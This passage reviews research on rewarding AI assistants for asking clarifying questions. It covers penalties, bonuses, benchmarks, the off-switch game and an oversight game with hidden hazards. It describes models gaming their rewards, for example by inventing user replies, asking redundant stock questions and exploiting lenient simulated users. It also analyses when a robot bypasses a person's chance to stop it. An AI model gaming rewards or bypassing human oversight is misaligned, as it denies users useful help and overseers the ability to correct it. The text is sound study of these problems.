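The trained assistant asked less as the penalty for asking rose, and it also responded sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose. The same model asked fewer questions at a higher penalty in Dong and colleagues' animal guessing game, but there it followed an explicit calculation of each question's value. Telling a model the penalty may not be enough to make it ask less when the penalty is higher.

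A higher penalty for asking should make an assistant drop its least useful questions first. Berant and colleagues tested this by working out the best action for each request at each penalty. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20, the trained assistant made 45% of the changes in action it should have made, and 49% of the changes it did make were right. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts, the figures were 62% and 58%. The penalty therefore controlled how often the assistant asked much better than it controlled which questions the assistant dropped.

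Training also improved the answers. Accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 19.9, compared with 16.4 for a version trained only on direct answers. The main results average accuracy over all the penalties for asking, so they don't show how much accuracy the assistant lost as the penalty rose.

### Charging by type of question or by length

Some questions ask for much more help than others. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, built a test in which a simulated robot looks for a particular object, such as one of several laptops in a building. If the score ignores the cost of questions, the robot can raise its success rate by asking for directions again and again. They therefore set a penalty for each type of question:

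- which way to go: 0.240
- what the object looks like: 0.182
- which room or region it is in: 0.162
- whether an object in view is the right one: 0.103

A failed search scores 0, and a successful one scores e^(−*s*), where *s* is the sum of the penalties. A successful search with one request for directions scores 0.79.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues had a language model estimate how much each kind of information reduces uncertainty, using navigation instructions that people had written. They based the penalties on these estimates, not on anybody's time, so the most informative question has the highest penalty. This makes sense for measuring how well a robot manages by itself, but a person who can say "down the corridor, second left" in three seconds would rather the robot asked than wandered about.

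The formula also requires a larger improvement from asking when the robot is already more likely to succeed. A request for directions is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 27% in relative terms, such as from 50% to at least 64%, or from 20% to at least 25%. A fairly competent robot therefore needs a gain of about 14 percentage points to justify the same question that a struggling one can justify with about 5, although the person's effort is the same.

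Zhao, Lin and colleagues found that a robot with access to the penalties for asking scored higher than one that never asked and one that treated all questions as having the same penalty. The gains were largest in hard searches. The robot was a language model following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what training on this score would produce.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark of 6,664 ambiguous requests, each with a list of possible meanings. An assistant gets 1 point for identifying the right meaning and loses a small amount for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. It also loses points for faults such as asking again when the meaning is already clear. Regret is the difference between the assistant's score and that of a planning program that works directly with the list of meanings.

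Ranking models by success rate gives a different order from ranking them by this reward. In an invented example, an assistant that identifies 80% of meanings and loses 0.25 points per conversation scores 0.55, while one that identifies 75% and loses 0.10 scores 0.65. Which assistant is better for people depends on whether the deductions match how much the conversation burdens them.

RegretBench's penalty for asking only roughly matches the effort that asking takes, because the main score penalises the assistant's words and leaves out the user's. "Describe everything that has gone wrong with the boiler" is a short question, but a tenant might need half an hour to answer it. Ta and colleagues also treat all meanings of a request as equally likely, after removing requests with one clearly dominant meaning. This makes questions more valuable than they would be for an advice service where nine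 tenants in ten want the repair.

### A bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained assistants with a method called CIGAsk, mainly on PACIFIC. A typical ambiguous request there asks for a figure without naming the year, when the accounts cover two years. The reward has three main parts:

- the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 1
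- an ambiguity bonus of 0.3 for asking at least once about an ambiguous request, with a penalty of 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one
- an information bonus for each question, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer

The ambiguity bonus depends only on whether the assistant asks, so a useless question earns as much as a good one. The information bonus is meant to reward good questions. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The bonus is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, within limits. If a reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the assistant earns 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42 points.

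Li and colleagues then removed each bonus in turn from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Accuracy | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No information bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the ambiguity bonus, the assistant rarely asked questions, and those it did ask were about twice as likely to fail. In two common types of failure, it wrote a question and then invented the user's reply, or it restated the request without asking anything. In both cases the user had nothing to respond to, so the assistant learned little.

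With the bonus, the assistant asked too much. About 160 of every 1,000 requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, the fully trained assistant would ask a question on about 140 of these and on about 218 of the 840 clear requests. In roughly 60% of the conversations where it asked a question, the question would be unnecessary. Compared with training without the ambiguity bonus, it would question about 300 more people per 1,000, for an accuracy gain equivalent to 59 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if the burden of a question to the person is less than about a fifth of the value of a right answer. The reported accuracy doesn't include that burden.

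The reward doesn't always make the assistant ask too much. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, the assistant asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. Asking too much can lower accuracy as well as waste time. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model that had to ask before every answer had an accuracy of 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly.

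Accuracy was 0.702 with an ambiguity bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was lower with a bonus of 0.1 than with no bonus, and the agent asked fewer questions with a bonus of 0.5 than with 0.3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so much of the pattern could be chance.

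*Clarify or Answer* (2026) made similar changes to the reward for an assistant that answers questions about images. Moderate changes to the reward weights made little difference, but a strong reward for using the correct format when asking questions made the assistant's questions less informative.

### A penalty for answering too soon

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench by altering 800 ordinary test questions. They removed details that the answer depends on, such as a patient's age and medical history, from half of the questions and added false claims to the other half. Each question has a checklist of what the assistant must find out or correct before it answers.

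They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar requests. At each turn before the last, it received:

- −2.0 for giving a final answer
- −0.8 for a question that addressed nothing on the checklist
- +0.8 for a question that addressed part of the checklist
- +1.0 for a question that addressed all of it

On the last turn, it received 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if it was still asking.

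With these values, a worse conversation can score higher. An assistant that infers the missing details and answers correctly at once scores −2, while one that asks about everything on the checklist and then answers wrongly scores 1 − 1 = 0. The formula also counts the checklist items in the latest question even if the assistant has already asked about them, so it doesn't discourage repetition.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng trained two versions, one on requests with missing details and one on requests with false claims. In the table, "complete" is the share of answers given only after the assistant had dealt with the whole checklist. "Redundant" is the share of conversations in which it asked another question after dealing with the whole checklist.

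| Test and training | Correct | Complete | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Missing details, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Missing details, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |
| False claims, untrained | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| False claims, trained on missing details | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| False claims, trained on false claims | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

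Training on missing details nearly doubled the share of correct answers on requests with missing details, and led to few redundant questions. The version trained on false claims dealt with the checklist far more often than the other version, but it got fewer answers right and asked redundant questions in almost half its conversations. Its training raised the quantity that the reward measures directly but made the answers worse.

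Zhao, Fang and Cheng conclude that accuracy consistently rises with coverage of the checklist. An exception is a stricter test with a single chance to ask, in which the version trained on false claims got 26% of requests containing such claims correct, compared with 20% for the other version.

The trained assistants also asked questions when requests were clear. On IN3, a separate benchmark, the untrained model answered every clear request without asking. The version trained on missing details answered 62.5% of them without asking, and the version trained on false claims answered 50%. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have included only a few clear requests. One would expect the training to increase questioning, because every training request had something missing or wrong.

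The stricter test requires the assistant to ask on its first turn and answer on its second. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% of the false-claim requests correctly under the normal rules but only 1% under the strict ones, because it usually answered on the first turn. It still dealt with the checklist in 73.5% of cases. The test counted those first replies as failures, though they would often have served a user well.

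### More questions without better results

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from 500 software fault reports in SWE-bench Verified and had a language model write questions about each shortened report. GPT-5 played the user and could see the full report. A coding agent then tried to fix the fault. As the number of questions grew, the share that could be answered from the full report fell, and the coding agent's success levelled off.

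They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, CLARITI, to ask better questions. The table gives results on 250 reports.

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | n/a |

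CLARITI led to three more fixes out of 250 than GPT-5, effectively a tie, while asking about two fewer questions per report. Nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions still had no answer in the report.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues use a reward that averages four scores, which measure whether the questions ask for new information, suit the user's report, ask for something the user could know, and seek the kinds of information that most help to fix faults. They describe how a model can exploit the later scores if the earlier ones are missing. If the reward doesn't penalise redundancy, the model can turn known facts into questions. For example, it can ask for a build's exit code after being told that the build failed with exit code 1. The question scores well for answerability because the user can always answer it, but the model learns nothing new. If the reward penalises only redundancy, the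 model can settle on stock questions, such as which version the user has, and ask them about every fault.

Removing the score for answerability cut the share of faults fixed from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% fixed without asking any questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's instructions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano did better with a slightly lower share.

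In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of questions instead of the penalty for each one. A small model asked questions on behalf of an agent handling simulated retail and airline customers. The agent's average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit. At higher limits it levelled off or declined, most clearly on the airline tasks. Some intermediate limits also shortened the whole interaction, because the agent had better information and took fewer useless actions.

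The clarifier's reward was how much a question and its answer raised the average log-probability of the customer's true goal. Not asking scored zero. With this reward and no forced questions, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. The untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent's success rate was 14.9%.

Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier on another model's ratings of how good its questions were. Average success fell to 13.2%, below the level with no clarifier. The whole decline came from the airline tasks, where success fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so this is a difference of about three tasks, but it is still a reason to be wary of rewarding questions for looking sensible.

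The two studies that reward information got different results when the model being trained estimated the information's value. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607 when they used the assistant in training, rather than a fixed copy, to estimate how much each reply had helped. The estimates shifted as the assistant changed. Deng and colleagues used the clarifier's own estimates throughout and saw steady improvement, so the problem may depend on the task or the training method.

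### Comparing asking with proceeding

A conversation can include a question and end well even if the question made no difference. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's effect directly. Starting from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent continues several times after asking the question and several times without being made to ask it. The question's value is the average task score in the first set minus the average in the second. The agent may still ask questions of its own in the second set, so the comparison measures only what this question adds.

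The value of a question changes as the agent learns. Suppose the advice service's assistant averages 40 points without asking about the boiler and 42 with the tenant's answer, because it makes little use of the answer. The question is then worth 2 points. After some training it uses answers well, and the averages rise to 45 and 60, so the question is worth 15. Later it learns to write a letter that suits most tenants, and the averages are 58 and 60, so the question is worth 2 points again. A designer who measured the value only once could leave the assistant asking too often or too rarely for most of its training.

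Huang and colleagues train two models together, a small controller that predicts the value of each possible question and an agent that learns from the scores of the conversations. They keep the controller's predictions up to date with new comparisons. When they stopped updating it after its initial training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

In the same six tests, choosing which questions to try in training by their predicted value worked better than choosing them by information gain, which can favour questions that don't affect any decision. In two of the tests, using information gain led to lower scores than using no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

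With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average in all ten main tests. On a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. Several of its other leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. On AskBench's requests with missing details, 48.4% of answers were correct, but the agent resolved everything on the checklist in only 34.9% of cases. Many of those correct answers would have counted as failures under a reward based on the checklist.

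CLEAT doesn't reward asking in itself, so an agent can't gain by asking useless questions. It still relies on the task score and any interaction penalties in the benchmark. When the controller is in use, the agent asks whenever the predicted gain is above zero. If the benchmark doesn't penalise taking up the user's time, the agent will ask a question predicted to raise the score by a tenth of a point, even if the user needs ten minutes to answer it.

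### Learning from simulated users

Language models simulated the users in nearly all of this work, and an agent can learn to exploit a simulated user just as it can exploit a reward model. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated customer revealed its goal in response to vague questions, the clarifier could earn a high reward without learning to ask good ones. They trained it with a stricter customer that gave information only when a question was specific and relevant.

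Training also suffers when the simulated user gives unreliable replies. Li and colleagues normally used GPT-4o as the user. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model instead, the assistant's accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller model's reply matched the intent it was supposed to have in only one. A 7-billion-parameter model's replies matched in all eight, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

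In AskBench, a single model plays the user, grades the answers and supplies the rewards, both in training and in the main tests. Some of what the assistant learned may therefore be specific to what that model accepts. In a limited check by Zhao, Fang and Cheng, other judges largely agreed about which final answers were correct. The check didn't cover the judgements about individual questions.

CLEAT would be especially hard to use with real people. It requires continuing the same conversation several times from the same point, with and without a question, and a tenant can have that conversation only once.

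## When people also pay to answer, and answer imperfectly

In the settings covered so far, people mostly answer the agent's questions correctly. In practice, they can misread a question, refuse to answer or lack information the agent has, and all of these affect whether asking is worthwhile.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can stop a person from switching it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of *U*, the value of its plan to her. It has three options:

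- carry out the plan without consulting her, which yields *U*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- tell her the plan and wait, after which she either allows it or switches the robot off

A rational person who knows *U* allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This is another case of the value of information, because the robot learns from her decision whether the plan is good for her.

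Suppose the advice service's assistant has drafted a letter and estimates an 80% chance that it is worth 50 points to the tenant and a 20% chance that it is worth −100. Sending the letter at once yields 20 points on average. Showing it first to a tenant who judges it correctly yields an average of 0.8 × 50 = 40.

The original game has no penalty for waiting. The table adds one, along with a chance that the tenant makes the wrong decision. That chance is the same for good and harmful letters.

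| Chance of harm, as the assistant estimates it | Tenant's error rate | Cost of showing the letter | Send at once | Show first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 40 | show |
| 20% | 0% | 25 | 20 | 15 | send |
| 20% | 10% | 6 | 20 | 28 | show |
| 20% | 40% | 0 | 20 | 16 | send |
| 2% | 0% | 0 | 47 | 49 | show |
| 2% | 0% | 6 | 47 | 43 | send |
| 2% | 10% | 0 | 47 | 43.9 | send |

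An overconfident assistant bypasses the tenant at a much lower cost or error rate. If the real chance of harm is 20% but the assistant estimates it at 2%, a cost of 6 points is enough to make it send the letter at once. The tenant then gets 20 points on average, instead of the 34 she would have got if the assistant had shown her the letter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of *U* has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This is sometimes the right result. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

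Errors do less damage if people make fewer of them when more is at stake. The paper models a fallible person as allowing a plan worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 25 points, the tenant would block 12% of the letters worth 50 points but allow only 1.8% of those worth −100. Showing her the letter would still yield about 35 points on average.

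*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a person of limited rationality will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But uncertainty alone is not enough. In the table, the assistant that puts the chance of harm at 20% still bypasses the tenant if showing her the letter costs 25 points or if she errs 40% of the time.

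### When only the robot knows about a hazard

The off-switch game assumes that the person can judge the plan once she hears it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops this assumption. In its game, the person knows what she wants, but only the machine knows how risky its proposal is.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator on the floor cannot see the sensor data and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The table gives the possible outcomes and their value to her.

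| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item falls | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| **Average value** | | **−840** | **+430** |

The robot doesn't know whether the operator is cautious or relaxed, and considers both equally likely. If she is cautious, her values are those in the table. If she is relaxed, she would not want a halt even if the bracket were damaged. The robot can go ahead with the retrieval or ask her first. Asking loses the two of them 100 points, and she can then allow the retrieval or halt it. A halt is worth 0.

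Suppose they have agreed that the robot will ask only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator knows that the bracket is damaged. If she is cautious, she halts the retrieval and avoids an average loss of 840 points. If *b* is the chance that she is cautious, asking gains 840*b* − 100 points on average, so the robot should ask if *b* is above 100/840, or about 0.12.

The 30% chance of a hazard affects how often the agreement is useful, but not this threshold, because the robot already knows about the hazard when it decides whether to ask. With even odds that the operator is cautious, the agreement adds an average of 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96 points per proposal.

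At even odds, asking is no longer worthwhile once it costs more than 420 points. Below that cost, a cautious operator always gets the halt she would want, so the gap is zero. Above it, the robot never asks, and the gap rises to 0.30 × 0.5 × 840 = 126 points per proposal. If a question really costs more than 420 points, the robot is right not to ask. But if the designer penalises the robot more than 420 points for a question that costs people only 100, the team loses 96 points of net value per proposal.

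Without the agreement, the operator may not treat a question as evidence of danger. She then allows the retrieval, because under her original estimate it is worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 points. The robot predicts this and doesn't ask, since asking would subtract 100 points and change nothing. It carries out the retrieval although it knows about the hazard, and the stack will probably topple. The operator would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

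Halting the robot may also take effort. If the operator loses 40 points by doing so, the robot's threshold for asking rises from 11.9% to 12.5%, and the operator's threshold for stepping in rises from 34% to 37%.

### When a question works as a warning

Tong concludes that a question works as a warning only if the operator understands that the robot asks when it has found a hazard. An interface can help by making this rule clear or by keeping questions rare enough to be informative.

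Tong's robot is never wrong about the bracket, but real sensors give false alarms. Suppose the robot asks about every hazardous retrieval and some safe ones. Each false alarm loses 100 points for the question, and half the time a cautious operator also halts a retrieval worth 430, so the average loss is 315. The agreement then gains 96 − 220.5*f* points per proposal, where *f* is the share of safe retrievals that the robot asks about. It stops being worthwhile when *f* reaches 44%, when about half of the questions are false alarms.

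A cautious operator would halt the robot whenever it asked if *f* was below 84%, because a question would still imply a chance of hazard above 34%. When *f* is between 44% and 84%, she responds sensibly to each question, but the team would do better if the robot never asked. The warning is therefore useful even with many false alarms, though not as many as the operator's behaviour would suggest.

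The warning in Tong's game is credible because the robot and the operator share the same reward. Even if questions were free, the robot would have no reason to raise a false alarm that might halt a good retrieval. A charge for asking can matter if their interests differ. Suppose the designer penalises the robot for accidents but not for lost time. With free questions, the robot could ask before every retrieval at no loss, and the operator would learn nothing from being asked. Any charge between 0 and 420 points gives the robot a reason to ask only about hazards, and once the operator knows this, she can rely on its questions. A moderate charge therefore narrows the gap in this case.

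An operator who ignores questions may still learn from accidents. In the warehouse example, one hazardous retrieval, which loses 840 points on average, is enough to change her behaviour if later proposals carry the same hazard. If the load falls, she knows the hazard is present. Even a normal pick raises her estimate of the hazard's probability from 30% to 46%, because a normal pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket as with a sound one.

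Tong also considers a robot that asks even though the operator will ignore the question this time, so that she is alert the next time. If *b* is above 0.12 divided by the discount factor (about 0.13 with a discount factor of 0.9), this is better than never asking. Tong leaves open how this compares with learning from accidents. In the warehouse example the ignored question would add nothing, because the retrieval goes ahead anyway and its outcome is enough to alert her.

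### Wrong answers

A cautious operator in Tong's game always makes the right decision once she knows about the hazard. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies answers that may be wrong. Its assistant remembers a user's preferences. When a remark contradicts its records, the assistant has to decide whether the user has really changed their mind. It can update the record, leave it alone or ask.

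They prove that asking is better than acting now if *e*, the agent's chance of error without asking, is greater than κ + ε. Here κ is the cost of the question as a fraction of the loss from a mistake, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. The proof compares the agent's expected losses, which are *e* if it acts now and κ + ε if it asks and follows the answer.

For the tenant with the broken boiler, the right letter earns 50 points, the wrong one earns none, and asking a question deducts 6, so κ is 0.12. There is an 80% chance that the tenant wants the repair, so *e* is 0.20. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 8% of tenants' answers are wrong. Asking yields 0.95 × 50 − 6 = 41.5 points at an error rate of 5% and 39 points at 10%, compared with 40 for acting without asking.

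The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- There are only two possibilities, which are equally likely before the agent looks at any evidence.
- Both kinds of mistake are equally bad.
- The answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever possibility is true, and its errors don't depend on anything the agent has already observed.
- The agent simply follows the answer.

The equal starting odds matter only for the paper's formula for the average error. The comparison in a single case works with whatever probability the agent has reached. An agent could also weigh the answer against its own evidence, but with a single binary answer this leaves the threshold unchanged, because the agent gains from asking only if the answer is more reliable than its own guess, and in that case it simply follows the answer.

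The assumption that mistakes are equally bad matters much more. Suppose giving notice for a tenant who wanted the repair is worth −200 points, and 5% of answers are wrong. Of 100 tenants, 20 want to leave and 19 of them say so, while 4 of the 80 who want the repair mistakenly say "leave". Giving notice for all 23 is worth 19 × 50 − 4 × 200 = 150 points, while sending them all a repair letter is worth 4 × 50 = 200. The assistant should therefore send a repair letter whatever the tenant says, so the question is worth nothing. If tenants never made mistakes, it would be worth 10 points per tenant.

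Asking again can restore some of that value. If the assistant asks for confirmation only when a tenant says "leave", and errors in the tenant's two answers are independent, the average result is 41.1 points after deducting points for the questions, slightly better than the 40 for never asking. But a tenant who misunderstood the question may well misunderstand it again.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem takes the accuracy of answers as given and is not evidence about how accurate real answers are. Their experiments don't test the rule directly, because the assistant asks when its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. In their benchmark, 79% of the assistant's questions came in cases labelled as needing one, and it asked in 70% of all such cases. When they replayed conversations from 40 real users, they answered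 the assistant's questions from stored labels, without errors.

An accurate answer from one person can still be wrong for others, such as a flatmate who wants to stay. However, all these models have only one person to please. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second person to future work.

### Unclear requests and changing goals

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which simulated users have limited patience, describe their goals badly and may change them without saying so. It covers online shopping, retail customer service and airline customer service. Each request contains at least one fault, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or an ambiguous phrase.

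A user normally starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses up 2 and each rejected proposal uses up 4, while the agent's own searches use none. When the patience runs out, the agent has to submit its best answer. Patience doesn't count towards the score, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

The table compares three agents built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first never asks the user questions, and the second asks them without restrictions. The third keeps a list of the user's requirements, checks its proposals against the list, and takes notes on which questions worked in earlier conversations. Scores are out of 100.

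| Setting | Can the goal change? | Never asks | Asks freely | Asks, with list and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | no | 61.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Shopping | yes | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Retail service | no | 73.4 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Retail service | yes | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Airline service | no | 56.9 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| Airline service | yes | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Asking helped most in retail service, where the agent's actions change customers' orders. Changing goals lowered every score. The list and notes made little difference when the goal stayed fixed but raised scores by about 3 to 4 points when it could change. The airline results are less certain because they varied by several points between runs.

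Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking consistently improves performance, but one of the seven published questioning methods they tested scored 45.6 in shopping, well below the agent that never asked. Another method explicitly compares the cost of a question with its expected benefit. It did slightly worse than free questioning in shopping and retail service, and slightly better in airline service. It also left shopping users with the least patience of any method, 1.5 out of 10. These results suggest that weighing the cost of each question doesn't guarantee fewer or better questions.

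Asking becomes more valuable when a request has several faults. With four faults per request, the airline score of the agent that never asked fell from 46.6 to 6.8, while the score with free questioning fell only from 55.3 to 46.5. In shopping, as the number of faults went from one to four, the share of free questions that addressed something the agent still needed to know rose from 36% to 63%, but the share of conversations in which the agent learned everything it needed fell from 34% to 25%.

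The user's willingness to answer mattered more than the method of asking. On the same retail tasks, free questioning scored 77.3 with a "dependent" user and 41.3 with an "avoidant" one. The dependent user starts with 12 points of patience and can give two details per answer. The avoidant user starts with 8 and declines half of the questions that deserve an answer. These users never give false answers, so the benchmark doesn't test the rule for wrong answers.

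A correct answer can also go out of date. In retail service, when an agent with free questions failed after the user's goal changed, its final result would have satisfied the previous goal 72% of the time. An agent that treats an early answer as permanent will see no reason to ask again.

Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations from ten weeks of use of a commercial agent platform. Among the conversations on which two automated judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. The conversations with a mismatch involved more tool use and received lower quality scores. This is evidence that miscommunication is common, but it may not have caused the lower scores, because harder tasks could produce both. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the mismatches a clarifying question would have resolved.
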